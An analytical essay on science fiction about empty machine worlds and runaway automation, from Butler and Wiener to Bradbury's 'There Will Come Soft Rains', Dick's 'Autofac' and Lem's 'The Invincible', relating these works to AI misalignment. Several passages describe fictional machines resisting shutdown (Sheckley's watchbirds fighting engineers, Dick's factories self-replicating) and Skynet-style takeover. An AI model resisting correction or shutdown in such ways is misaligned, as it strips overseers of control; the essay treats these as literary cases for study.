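# Fiction about abandoned machine worlds and runaway automation, and its influence on ideas of AI risk

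## Stories of empty machine worlds and of machines with the wrong goal

An abandoned machine world is a fictional setting in which automated systems keep running after their makers or users have died, left or lost control. Science fiction writers have used it repeatedly since the 1930s. In a closely related kind of story, a machine pursues the goal its makers gave it until it reaches a result that nobody wanted. Both appear in arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), partly because many researchers fear a capable system that does what someone told it to do and harms people in the process. The paperclip maximiser, a famous thought experiment, is a story of the second kind, about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Film audiences are probably more familiar with the robot revolt, in which machines turn on people out of hatred, resentment or a wish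 for freedom.

### Three kinds of story

In John W. Campbell's short story "Twilight" (1934), a time traveller visits Earth seven million years from now and finds machines doing all the work for a human race that has lost its curiosity and is slowly dying out. People deserted many of the cities long ago, but machines still keep them in perfect order because nobody remembers how to stop them or cares enough to find out. These machines work as they should, continuing upkeep that made sense while people lived there. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Automation* lists "Twilight" with Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) and "Night" (1935) as stories in which machines outlive their builders.

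Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953) is about machines with the wrong goal. The American government releases thousands of flying machines, called watchbirds, to stop murders before they happen. Macintyre, an engineer, explains that their circuits contain the purpose of stopping living organisms from committing murder, defined as an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles or otherwise stops the functions of another. The watchbirds can detect most murderers by changes in their glands and brain waves. Because some murderers show no such changes, the watchbirds also have learning circuits, which they use to look for new cases that fit the definition and share them with one another.

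Violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, a fisherman with a starving family, and a surgeon, whose patient dies on the table. Soon they are protecting wheat from being harvested and a car engine from the driver who wants to switch it off, and famine sets in. The watchbirds do nothing about the famine because they respond only to acts, and letting someone starve is an omission.

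AI researchers use the term misalignment for this kind of gap between what a machine pursues and what the people it affects want or need. Macintyre concludes that the engineers should have qualified their conditions. His employer, Gelsen, replies more convincingly that they would have to know just what murder is to qualify them properly, and that if they knew that, they would not need watchbirds.

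Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920) introduced the word "robot" and set much of the pattern for stories of robot revolt. Its robots are factory-made workers with bodies of flesh. One of them, Radius, refuses to keep working and announces that he wants "to be master over people". Soon a manifesto orders robots everywhere to kill all mankind. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet comes to see all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Skynet's motive is closer to fear than to hatred, but the plot still depends on a machine that regards humanity as its enemy.

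### Why the machines need no malice

Čapek's robots could not revolt without human resentment and ambition, so he has to make them more human first. Dr. Gall, a scientist at the factory, has been building a more sensitive type, and when he examines the robot Radius, he finds that its heart is fluttering and it is sweating with fear. In a fuller translation of *R.U.R.*, the robots say they carried out the massacre because they wanted to be like people, and history books had taught them what this required.

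Sheckley deliberately rules out machine consciousness as the cause. When Gelsen worries that the machines might wake up and decide to rule the world, Macintyre answers that they have no more consciousness or volition than a car or a thermometer. He is right, and the disaster happens anyway. The watchbirds fight off engineers who try to switch them off, which looks like a will to live but follows from their rule against murder. After one factory shuts some of them down, the rest begin to treat shutdown as murder, because it stops an organism's functions and nobody has told them that they are not organisms. Their circuits still contain an order to return to the factory for servicing, but the order to preserve life is stronger.

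An abandoned machine world needs even less, only a task, a supply of power and parts, and a machine that never checks whether anyone still wants the result. Such a machine need not have any attitude toward people.

*R.U.R.*, the most famous of the revolt stories, shows how far these plots can overlap, because it ends in an abandoned machine world. Mankind is dying out from convenience before any robot gives the order to kill. Human births have stopped, and Dr. Gall says that robots have made people superfluous and that the universities are petitioning for limits on production. The shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". The robots' manifesto ends by telling them to return to work, since "Work must not be stopped." They obey, and in the epilogue they report a billion tons of coal dug in one year and nine million spindles turning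 day and night, with no room left for what they have made. Alquist, the last man alive, asks, "For whom?" Radius replies that the robots had thought it was for future generations. But the formula for making robots has been burned, and within twenty years none will be left.

### From Butler to the automation debates

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, half in jest. He argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, and that people are breeding their own successors by giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power". He expected these machines to have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and to keep people much as people keep horses and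 dogs, probably in more comfort than before. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and said that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun.

Butler thought the machines were still held back by their inability to reproduce without human help. Engineers now call a machine a self-replicator if it can build copies of itself from materials around it. Čapek's robots are doomed because they are not self-replicators. The later fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the living world to make more of themselves, rests on the assumption that somebody has built self-replicators.

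Butler put the same ideas into *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has banned machinery. According to his preface, the newspaper letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The SF Encyclopedia traces to *Erewhon* the idea of a mechanical life-system that sustains itself and evolves on its own, though most of that idea had appeared in the letter nine years earlier. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the danger is instead that the automated production people depend on for everything will break down. The subject had also spread beyond fiction by 1951, when Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, remarked that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes. Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is about a hopeless revolution against automation.

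Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did more than most to connect the fiction with engineering. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) covered control and communication in animals and machines. The following year *The New York Times* asked him for an article on the coming machine age, but a series of mix-ups kept it from being published. It stayed in an archive until 2012, and John Markoff later published excerpts in the newspaper. Wiener foresaw factories with almost no employees and routine workers whom nobody would hire at any price. He also warned that machines would do what people asked of them, "not what we ought to ask them to do".

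Wiener developed the warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article that answered those who had laughed at Butler. Butler's machines had only power, Wiener wrote, while the new ones also had "a certain degree of thinking and communication". He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many bottles that the unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Output here is a proxy, a measurable goal that someone gives a machine in place of what people care about. A proxy can work well for years, as output does while customers are still buying. In Wiener's other example, a machine that learns to fight from war games will pursue whatever the rules of the game count as winning. If those rules leave out what the country wants, the machine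 may secure "a nominal victory on points" and lose the nation.

The bottle factory is also a modest case of runaway automation, an automated process that continues or grows after it no longer serves anyone, and that people cannot stop. It does not strictly fit this definition, because the owner could have stopped the factory if he had known in time that he needed to.

### Four questions to put to a story

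These varied stories are easier to compare if we ask of each one what the machine's goal is, who set it, who is left to benefit, and why nobody can stop it.

The goal that matters is the one the machine actually works towards, which may differ from the stated one. The watchbirds' makers would have said the goal was safety from murderers. In practice, the watchbirds tried to prevent any act that stopped anything from functioning. For the first weeks nobody could tell the two goals apart, because both made the streets quieter.

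These stories differ in whether anyone in particular is responsible for the machines' goal. In *Watchbird*, the manufacturers are happy to save the world at first, but once things go wrong they insist it was a government project. In Butler's letter, no one is to blame, because each buyer simply picks the more useful machine, and together those choices give machines control. This is harder to fix than a badly written instruction, which its author could rewrite.

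When Alquist asks "For whom?", he is asking who benefits, and the answer differs between stories that otherwise look alike. Campbell's deserted cities serve nobody. Wiener's factory still has an owner, but each bottle it makes leaves him worse off. Butler's domesticated humans may be better off than before, so anyone who objects has to explain what they have lost other than comfort.

The works differ most in why nobody can stop the machine. In "Twilight" people have forgotten how, and in Butler's letter they depend on the machines too heavily to give them up. Sheckley's watchbirds have no central control, so engineers can switch them off only one at a time, at the weekly service, and soon the watchbirds stop coming in. Gelsen proposes letting them wear out, which would take between six months and a year. With famine spreading, the government instead orders armoured Hawks to hunt them. Like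 the watchbirds, the Hawks are self-controlled and have no restricting circuits, because speed matters most. The story ends as a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organism to kill.

In Wiener's explanation, people control a machine through feedback, by seeing what is happening and then correcting it. A machine that works faster than its operators can follow breaks that loop, even if the off switch is within reach. He compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. His explanation carries over from fiction to real machinery more easily than the others, because it requires neither forgetfulness nor a fight and assumes only that the machine is fast and complex.

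### Three meanings of influence

People who write about AI and science fiction often say that a story "influenced" the debate. The word can cover three different claims: that the story supplied a word or an image, that it changed how likely people think some outcome is, or, most boldly, that it changed what somebody did.

A borrowed word or image is the easiest kind of influence to establish. It requires two texts, dates in the right order, and preferably an acknowledgement. The word "robot" easily meets this standard. So does Wiener's debt to older tales, since he names Butler, the sorcerer's apprentice whose enchanted broom nearly drowns him, and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Resemblance alone is weaker evidence. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post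 on the discussion site LessWrong, notes the strong overlap between Wiener's article and the site's discussions of AI risk. Wiener's ideas could have reached the site's members indirectly, or people thinking about the same problem could equally have arrived at the same worry.

The best way to test whether a story changed people's beliefs is to randomly assign who sees it, then ask everyone how probable they think the outcome it depicts is, ideally again some weeks later. A survey finding that fans of *The Terminator* fear AI more than other people do would be weak evidence that the film caused their fear, because fearful people may seek out frightening films.

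Showing that a story influenced someone's actions requires a particular decision, a record that the person had the story in mind beforehand, and some reason to think they would have chosen differently without it. The last is usually missing. Recollections years later are poor evidence for it, because it is easy to credit a favourite book for a choice that had many causes.

The claims can be hard to separate even in Wiener's case alone. In the 1949 article he rated the wisdom of folk tales "far beyond the books of our sociologists" on how people handle power, which suggests that the tales had some influence on his expectations. By 1960 his case rested largely on engineering. IBM had a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. That argument holds without the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice and the broom.

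## Bradbury's house that goes on serving a dead family

Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950) follows an automatic house in California through one day of cooking, cleaning and entertaining for a family that died in a nuclear war. The story has no human characters, so nobody is left to switch the house off, whereas the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have stopped it. Bradbury set the story on 4 August 2026, and it drew new attention when that date arrived.

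### A day in the house

At seven in the morning a clock sings that it is time to get up. The stove makes breakfast for two adults and two children: eight eggs, eight pieces of toast, sixteen slices of bacon, two coffees and two glasses of milk. A voice from the kitchen ceiling gives the date and reminds the family of a birthday, an anniversary and some bills. The garage door opens for a driver and after a while closes again. At half past eight a metal wedge scrapes the uneaten food into the sink, and later robot mice come out of the walls to clean the rugs.

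Bradbury waits until ten o'clock in the story to reveal that this is the last house standing in a city of rubble that glows at night. The garden sprinklers come on and wet the west wall, which the blast has charred except in five places. The white paint survives there in the shapes of a man mowing a lawn, a woman picking flowers, a boy who has just thrown a ball, the ball itself, and a girl with her hands up to catch it.

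At noon the family's dog, starving and covered with sores, whines on the porch. The front door recognises its voice and opens. The dog searches the upstairs rooms, then lies down outside the kitchen, where the stove is making pancakes behind a closed door. It runs in circles and dies. An hour later the mice detect decay, and soon the incinerator in the cellar glows. Someone had programmed the door to recognise the dog's voice, but no machine feeds the dog, presumably because that was a person's job.

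In the afternoon the house sets out martinis and bridge tables, then fills the nursery with filmed lions and giraffes, then runs a hot bath. At five past nine a voice asks Mrs. McClellan which poem she would like. When she does not answer, the voice concludes that she has no preference and picks a poem at random, by her favourite poet, Sara Teasdale. Teasdale published the poem in 1918, during the First World War. In it, birds, frogs and plum trees carry on after a war, and none of them would mind "if mankind perished utterly".

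At ten that night the wind drives a branch through the kitchen window and spills cleaning solvent over the stove, starting a fire. The house shuts its doors, sprays water from the ceilings and sends out mechanical rats carrying more water. Then a pump stops. The reserve water is gone, because the house has used it to fill baths and wash dishes "for many quiet days". That phrase also shows that the war happened more than a day earlier, although the NPR radio segment *Today is the day after Ray Bradbury's post-apocalyptic world* (2026) places the story on the day after it. As the house burns, all its machines run at once, and one voice keeps reading poetry in the burning study. By dawn a single wall remains, and a voice inside it repeats that today is August 5, 2026.

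### How the date moved, and how readers marked it

The first magazine version of "There Will Come Soft Rains", published in *Collier's* in May 1950, is set in April 1985. Bradbury changed the date to August 2026 in *The Martian Chronicles*, which came out within days of the magazine. A 1997 edition of the book moved it to August 2057. Members of a Bradbury message board puzzled over the differences in *2 versions of There Will Come Soft Rains?*, and one guessed that the later date was meant to keep the story in the future. The contents page of a *Martian Chronicles* typeset in December 2011 has August 2026 again.

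Most of the people who wrote about the date in 2026 expressed some mixture of relief and unease. NPR's presenters were happy to report on 5 August that humans were still here. Michael Grossberg's *The fire this time* (2026) noted that millions of homes are now automated to some degree. Jace Einfeldt's *Soft Rains* (2026) is an essay by a father whose daughter was born on the day Bradbury's clocks tick in an empty house. In Pleasanton Weekly's *Reflecting on our world on Ray Bradbury's famous date* (2026), Reem Peerzada asked whether progress means anything if people leave the best parts of themselves behind. These pieces are good evidence that people remember the story, but not that it changed what anyone expects of machines.

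### What nobody told the house

The house's goal is to keep to a timetable that the family or the builder set. Nobody benefits from it now, and everyone who could have cancelled it is dead. Judged by the timetable, 4 August goes almost perfectly until the fire.

The instruction "make breakfast at seven" was only a way of feeding the McClellans. While they were alive, following it also served its purpose, so nobody had any cause to write the purpose down. This failure differs from the one in *Watchbird*, where the machines extended a bad definition until it covered surgeons and wheat. The house does not extend its instructions. It did not kill the family, and it does exactly what they would have wanted if they had been there.

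The house can hear a dog, smell decay and snap up a window shade when a sparrow touches the glass. It asks visitors for a password. Any of this equipment could probably have detected that nobody had come to breakfast, but nobody connected it to the stove. Bradbury writes that the dog realised, "as the house realized, that only silence was here". If we take that line literally, the house knows the family is gone and sets out the bridge tables anyway. It seems more likely that he was briefly personifying the house, as he does the mice when he calls them angry.

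The poem is the clearest case. Somebody designed the house to choose one when the listener does not reply. This is sensible, since a tired person may not want to answer questions at nine in the evening, but it also means the house treats a dead listener the same way as an undecided one. The more smoothly a machine handles missing answers, the less likely it is to detect that something is wrong.

The Lamp's *The House Does Not Need You*, a review essay, goes further and argues that the machines do not notice that people are gone "because they never noticed we were there in the first place". This is a little too strong, since the house has stored Mrs. McClellan's taste in poetry. But it stored her taste as one more setting, which can stay in place after she dies.

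The service leaves no living thing in the story worse off except the dog. It is disturbing because it has changed so little now that it is worthless. Bradbury compares the house to an altar with ten thousand attendants whose gods have gone away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later imagined a similar situation on a far larger scale, an "uninhabited society" with advanced technology but no being whose welfare matters.

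### Cities that outlast curiosity

Campbell's "Twilight" (1934) had already described the same situation on the scale of a planet. Its time traveller walks into a city in Nevada that people left at least 150,000 years earlier, and perhaps 300,000. A taxi starts at once, a restaurant serves him dinner, and a telephone system that carries no calls works as soon as he presses a button.

Bradbury's house fails when its tank runs dry, but the machines in Campbell's cities keep each other supplied. They order raw materials from machines in other cities, and freight machines deliver them. Worn-out machines go to a workshop where other machines rebuild them, an arrangement that Philip K. Dick later made sinister in "Autofac". The cities are still running because their builders were such good engineers, but the traveller thinks the builders forgot one thing: "They didn't realize that things shouldn't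 go on forever."

Unlike the McClellans, some of Campbell's people are still alive, in two North American cities and a few places elsewhere in the solar system. The machines feed, clothe and transport them. Some live for three thousand years, but a city of 100,000 has only one birth a month. One man can do quadruple integrals in his head, but he would not have thought to do one if the traveller had not asked.

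In Campbell's "Twilight", comfort only partly explains humanity's decline. People lost their technical knowledge because the machines left them no need for it, but Campbell describes their loss of curiosity more as the old age of a species. He also adds a cause that has little to do with comfort. People had set out to destroy disease and insects, which upset the balance of nature, so they had to destroy weeds, then grazing animals, then life in the sea. This campaign is the most destructive runaway process in the story, and the traveller compares it to the machines because people started it and could not stop it.

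As a remedy, he restarts five thinking machines that someone switched off ages ago and orders them to build a curious one. Such a machine might at least ask what a deserted city is for, a question that the repair machines never raise and the surviving people never pursue. It is much less clear whether its answer would help those people.

### Machines that know the people are gone

Roger Zelazny's "For a Breath I Tarry" (1966) is a good argument that a sensor to detect the family's death would not have been enough to stop Bradbury's house. Solcom, a computer in orbit, is rebuilding the Earth. It knows that mankind is extinct, and has rules for burying any human remains its machines dig up, but it keeps building cities because people ordered it to.

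Solcom also has a rival, Divcom, a backup computer deep underground that people authorized to take over if Solcom was damaged. A stray atomic missile hit Solcom, which then repaired itself. The two have argued ever since, and each demolishes what the other builds. They disagree over whether the order meant any damage or only irreparable damage, which the people who wrote it could have settled in a sentence.

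Frost, the machine that runs the northern hemisphere for Solcom, finishes its duties in a few hours a day and studies Man as a hobby. When it asks Solcom what the rebuilding is for, Solcom can answer only that Man ordered it and that nobody may question Man's orders. Frost works out for itself that Man ordered it because people wanted somewhere to live. "What good is a house with no one to live in it?" it asks. The same question fits Bradbury's house, though the similarity does not prove that one story influenced the other.

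So a machine has to know both that its users are dead and what the order was for, and it has to be free to act on that purpose. Even Frost does not conclude that construction should stop. It grows human bodies using cells from frozen corpses and moves its mind into one. The new man's first words are "I – fear", and his despair persuades the other machines that he is human and that they must obey him. He tells Solcom and Divcom to take a hemisphere each and cooperate.

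Before this, Frost shows few signs of missing anybody. It watches a sunset in California and reports a normal level of function. Of the machines, the Ancient Ore-Crusher comes closest to grief. It killed the last man by accident because its hammer was slow to stop, and it wanders the Earth carrying his bones and makes every machine it meets listen to its confession.

In Greg Bear's *Strength of Stones* (1981), the people are missing because their machine cities expelled them. Jews, Christians and Muslims buy a planet, rename it God-Does-Battle, and hire the greatest living architect to build the cities. He tries and fails to reconcile what they demand with what would work best for them. The expulsion comes after about a century, according to a reader's review on Goodreads. The cities can still move, grow and look after an inhabitant's every need, and the exiles outside see them as a lost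 Eden.

Hachette's summary of *Strength of Stones* says that the cities decided they no longer needed people and are now crumbling because they have no purpose. This reverses Bradbury's story, in which the empty house keeps to its timetable. The cities' dependence on people, which looks like the obvious repair for the McClellans' house, did not protect the settlers, because the cities misjudged what they needed and found out only after the people had gone.

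### The bomb or the machines

Strong evidence supports the plainer reading of "There Will Come Soft Rains" as a story about nuclear war. Bradbury recalled in 1984 that he wrote it after seeing a photograph of a wall in Hiroshima that preserved the shadows of people the bomb had killed. The Teasdale poem that gives the story its title is a war poem. In 2004 he told NPR, "I make warnings, but I don't predict a cataclysm." AI StopWatch's *There Will Come Soft Rains* (2026), a post by a former English teacher, compares the house's voice to Amazon's Alexa, but the fear it describes comes from the Cold War. As a child, the writer had a recurring nightmare of a flash and a mushroom cloud.

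This reading accounts for the dead family, the glow and the silhouettes, but it does not by itself explain why Bradbury gives nearly the whole story to household appliances, when a ruined street would have made the point about the bomb. AI StopWatch gives a good partial answer, which is that the machines show who died. The children's filmed safari, the father's cigar and the mother's poem outline the missing family much as the paint on the west wall does. This does not explain the house's oddities, such as its defensive reaction to sparrows and the water it wastes on baths for nobody.

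Those details make more sense if the story is also about automation. The online summary of NPR's segment overstates this by having the story predict a world "where machines would take over", which doesn't happen in it. The essay in The Lamp makes a more careful case, using an incident from Joanna Stern's book *I Am Not a Robot*. A self-driving Waymo taxi carrying Stern's family was confused by a photographer leaning out of another car, and it braked and stopped half off a highway. The essay argues that such a car protects its maker from liability at the passengers' expense. If so, that is a real case of a proxy displacing the people it stood for, but it resembles *Watchbird* more than Bradbury's story. His house never worked against its owners, and it would have kept the McClellans comfortable if they had been at home on 4 August.

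Welch D. Everman's essay *August 2026* tries to join the two readings. Everman argues that the house and the bomb come from the same technology and differ only in degree, since the house had already made people superfluous and the bomb completed the process. This would explain why Bradbury put them in one story. The silhouettes on the wall are evidence against the argument, though. The house had a remote-control mower and a nursery full of lions, yet the bomb caught the father mowing, the mother picking flowers and the children outside with a ball. Everman also writes that technology, like nature, can go on without humanity, but this house can do so only until its water runs out.

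## War machines and factories left running in Dick and Lem

Bradbury's house keeps making breakfast because everyone who could cancel it is dead. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), people are still alive and stand in the road in front of a delivery truck. They badly want a network of automatic factories to hand over control, but they cannot find an order it will accept. Dick describes their attempts in such detail that parts of the story read like a report on a control problem.

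### Trying to refuse the milk

The network dates from the early days of the Total Global Conflict, a nuclear war that began about five years before the story opens. The Institute of Applied Cybernetics controlled the factories and gave them priority for raw materials over the civilians they were supposed to supply. The war destroyed the knowledge of how to instruct the factories. The fighting is over, but driverless trucks still bring food, clothes, razor blades and medical supplies to the settlements, and the factories' search teams still comb the country for ore. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole, and it has already used up half a dozen basic minerals.

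O'Neill, a visitor from the Chicago region, knows more about the system than almost anyone left. He once shorted out a factory's fence and stole some of its data tapes, and the factory then built a better fence. He thinks the network would recognize perhaps half a dozen signals out of a billion, and that the survivors have to rediscover them. So he lists things to try on the truck that serves the Kansas City settlement.

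He and two local men, Perine and Morrison, first smash a delivery. The truck radios its factory and drops an identical load. They put that load back on the truck, which pauses and then dumps it again faster than they can reload it. Finally they drink some of the milk in front of the truck's sensors, spit it out, curse and kick over the tank. The truck ejects a metal cylinder containing a form for describing the defect.

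The form lists defects including contaminated, sour, rancid and crushed. O'Neill tells the others to tick nothing, because the factory would test a sample, find no fault and ignore them. In the blank space at the bottom they write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". Because the word is nonsense, the factory has no test for it and has to send a machine to ask what it means.

### Why no order counts

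The factory's representative is an upright machine that speaks in a voice a technician recorded before the war. It says the milk passes every test, so the settlers must be using standards that the network does not have. O'Neill uses the opportunity to define "pizzled" as the condition of a product made when there is no need for it.

The representative answers that its analysis shows a need for milk, that the network controls all the equipment for making it, and that its original instructions list milk as essential to the human diet. O'Neill says they would rather go without until they can find cows, but there are no cows. Morrison says they will make synthetic milk themselves, and the representative replies that the network will keep supplying them until they have another source. O'Neill then drops the pretence and tells it that the war is over and people want the factories back. It replies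 that shutdown "is not geared to begin until network production merely duplicates outside production". Its sampling finds no outside production, so the network will keep running.

This condition is quite good in itself. Anyone planning civilian supplies in a nuclear war would worry about a factory that stopped on command, because the enemy might fake the command or a frightened official might give it too early. Tying shutdown to a measurable fact guards against both. But the network owns the machinery and takes the ore, so outside production cannot start unless the network allows it, and nothing in its instructions requires it to.

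Two safeguards have therefore failed. The Institute could presumably have overridden the factories, but its knowledge is gone. The automatic condition might have replaced a human order, but it depends on evidence that the network prevents from appearing. O'Neill would need only the Institute's signals to give the order, or a working dairy plant to produce milk as evidence for the representative.

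Perine makes the best objection when he shouts, as the machine heads for the door, that the network treats people as incapable of running things and never gives them a chance to try. It might have been enough for the Institute to tell the factories to release one plant for six months and see whether anyone got fed. But an immediate and complete shutdown might well have been a disaster. From a helicopter, O'Neill and Morrison later see people living out of the factories' reach, gaunt and ragged, working a few barren acres without tools.

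The goal in "Autofac" is much better than the one in *Watchbird*, since the autofacs' deliveries keep people alive. But the settlers also want to run their own industry and to have some minerals left when they do, and the network's instructions cover neither. When the settlers beat the network's representative to pieces, a repair team sweeps up the parts and an identical machine comes in. It tells them, correctly by the standard it was given, that destroying network equipment is "detrimental to best human interests" because raw materials are running low.

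### A heap of tungsten

The remark about raw materials gives O'Neill another idea. The settlers go through their back-order slips, which list goods the factories have failed to deliver, and work out which materials each factory lacks. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, so the settlers strip it from surgical instruments, cutting tools, electrical switches and magnets, and pile it up where the two factories' territories overlap, at the same distance from each.

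Pittsburgh's search machines arrive first and begin carting the heap away. Then a machine from Detroit rams the leading cart. Both factories send reinforcements, then weapons, and begin recruiting allies. The Kansas City settlement receives notice that all shipments are suspended.

O'Neill now uses the factories' existing orders instead of looking for a new one they will accept. Each factory must collect scarce material, and evidently none has instructions for sharing it, so he can start a war between them. Exploiting this fixed goal is far easier than changing it, but it gives O'Neill no more control than before. He is frightened as soon as the plan works, because he cannot call off the war either.

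Thirteen months later the settlement has horse-drawn carts, a telegraph, homemade clothes and ragged fields of wheat. A missile from San Francisco follows a damaged ore cart through the gates of the Kansas City factory and blows up the factory. O'Neill looks at what remains of the town and wonders whether this was what they were after. Dick does not remark on it, but the wheat and the clothes are outside production, which the representative could not find. The settlers have accidentally begun to meet the shutdown condition they started a war to get around.

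They climb down into the ruins to look for machine tools. Far below, a sealed level is still working and firing small metal pellets into the sky through a nozzle in the hillside. O'Neill finds one that has split open. Machines smaller than ants are crawling out and building something. Farther along the gully, the machines from another pellet have built enough for him to recognise a miniature copy of the factory. He supposes some pellets may be fast enough to leave the Earth. Dick does not say whether the copies carry the old shutdown condition. If they do, the settlers' wheat might at last help to meet it. O'Neill says he doesn't know whether the discovery is for better or worse.

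### Too stupid and too clever

In a 1976 note reproduced on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick explained that he had thought fully automated factories might begin to show "the instinct for survival which organic living entities have", and might find solutions similar to those of living things. The pellets do resemble seeds, but the plot does not need an instinct. A destroyed factory cannot deliver milk, so an order to keep delivering milk is already a reason to repair, defend and copy the factory. AI researchers call survival an instrumental goal in cases like this, meaning that a system pursues it because it helps with almost any other goal.

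Other readers have taken the story to be about society more than machines. The writer Thomas Disch, who reprinted it in his 1971 anthology *The Ruins of Earth*, called it one of the earliest ecology warnings in science fiction. The critic Hazel Pierce connects it with planned obsolescence and conditioned buying habits, and describes the survivors as burdened by too many manufactured goods. Steven Owen Godersky sees "a kind of utopia" whose inhabitants want their means of production back. The text best supports Disch's reading, because the vanishing minerals turn a nuisance into an emergency. O'Neill does ask for the means of production back, as Godersky says, but "utopia" is too favorable a word for a settlement among bomb craters.

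The glut Pierce describes is harder to find. *Autofac (short story, streaming episode)*, a review on Robotics Through Science Fiction signed Robin, makes the same assumption and bases an objection on it. Robin argues that the factories are too stupid to notice that a shrunken population no longer needs their output, yet clever enough to adapt to every attack, and that these traits are hard to believe in the same machine.

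Most of the evidence in the story suggests that the factories are not overproducing. The settlers place orders, the factories analyse their needs, and the tungsten plan depends on a stack of orders that the factories could not fill. When deliveries stop, the town falls apart. The network measures demand reasonably well, but it cannot revise the rule for when to stop, which is the one thing O'Neill needs to discuss with it. A system may be very good at finding ways to meet its goals and still have no way to change them.

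Part of the objection still holds. The representative says that it cannot think conceptually and can only reassemble material it already has. Soon afterwards, the same network invents bombs that Judith O'Neill considers better than anything people had in their own war. This is hard to reconcile with the representative's statement, or with the network's failure to cope with the word "pizzled".

The review's real-life comparison is with the Saginaw Vanguard plant, a heavily automated factory that General Motors opened in 1982 under its chief executive Roger Smith. The plant won awards and ran very well, but the company closed it in 1992 because it had more capacity than it needed. Automated capacity had exceeded demand, but the stop order worked because General Motors owned the plant, knew that it was not selling enough cars, and had the power to close it.

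### Killers that improve themselves, and a lost password

Dick had already written about automatic factories in "Second Variety", published in May 1953. The SF Encyclopedia describes it as extending the idea of "Autofac" to warfare, although "Autofac" came out two and a half years later. In the story, the United Nations is at war with the Soviet Union. It has released small bladed robots called claws and left underground factories to build, repair and redesign them without supervision. The factories begin making models that kill men of both armies. These models look like people, among them a wounded soldier and a small boy with a teddy bear, so that real soldiers will let them into their bunkers.

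The claws' makers built them to kill an enemy, but after the redesigns they kill their owners as well. At the end Major Hendricks, an officer on the side that built them, realises that one type has made a bomb to use against the other types. O'Neill needed a heap of tungsten to get his machines to fight each other, whereas the claws do so unprompted.

In Tsutomu Nihei's manga series *BLAME!* (1997–2003), machines called Builders have extended a city for so long that it is far larger than the Earth, and they are still building. People used to control the city through a network called the Netsphere, which recognised its users by a gene. Almost nobody has the gene any more, so the city's security system treats the descendants of its owners as intruders and kills them. The hero, Killy, searches level after level for someone who still carries it. Such a person could order the Builders to stop,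 whereas O'Neill in Dick's "Autofac" does not know what to say to his factories.

### A planet with no orders left

Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964) goes further, depicting machines that no longer have any instructions to countermand. A heavily armed spaceship, the Invincible, lands on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the Condor. Something has wiped the memories of the Condor's crew and left them as helpless as infants.

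Lauda, one of the expedition's scientists, works out a probable history, which the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles (2020) describes in detail in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*. In it, a ship from another solar system landed on Regis III millions of years ago. The living travellers died, but their automatic machines kept running. The machines could make modified copies of themselves, and they competed with the planet's native life and with one another. Variation, copying and competition are all that natural selection requires, and it produced machines that nobody had designed for the life they now lead.

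The machines that survived ran on sunlight and were not the most intelligent. Selection favoured small machines because they needed less energy. The only ones left are a kind of metal shrub and swarms of tiny flying automata, which the crew compare to flies. One automaton alone is harmless and can do almost nothing, but when threatened the swarms gather into huge clouds and produce an electromagnetic field strong enough to erase a person's memory. The cloud also scrambles the electronic brain of the Cyclops, the crew's most powerful robot, and the Invincible has to destroy the robot.

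Questions about goals and beneficiaries, which suit other stories in this tradition, therefore fit the swarm poorly. Its ancestors presumably had work to do for the travellers, but nothing of that work remains. It has no goal of the kind Dick's factories have, only reactions that selection has preserved because swarms without them did not last. It also has no rule for when to stop, so the crew have nothing to satisfy or exploit as O'Neill did with the tungsten. The swarm cannot plan an attack on the ship, but it can still defeat people who are able to plan, which counts against the view that a machine must be intelligent to be dangerous.

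This lack of purpose also limits the danger. Dick's factories will go anywhere for ore, but the swarm leaves alone whatever does not disturb it. Rohan, the ship's navigator, discovers this when he searches on foot for four missing crew members who are almost certainly dead. Captain Horpach has left him to decide whether to risk a man's life on the search, and Rohan chooses to go himself. He wears a device that masks his brain activity and takes care to stay calm. He finds some of the bodies, and the cloud does not stop him from leaving. He comes back convinced that "not everything everywhere is for us" and wants the planet left as it is.

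Hayles treats this search as the point where human and machine values diverge. The crew regard each person as irreplaceable and need to believe that others would risk a life for them, so they will risk one for men who are probably dead. Any fly in the swarm, by contrast, can be replaced by another just like it. After escalating its attacks for most of the book, the expedition leaves, because destroying the swarm would now mean wrecking the planet. O'Neill could not leave his factories behind because they were on the only planet he had.

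Hayles also credits Lem with anticipating artificial life, a field that got its name only in 1986. Computer simulations have since reproduced the movements of fish schools and bird flocks using a few rules for how each animal responds to its four or five nearest neighbours. These simulations make the behaviour of Lem's swarm more believable, but they do not show that selection among machines would produce it.

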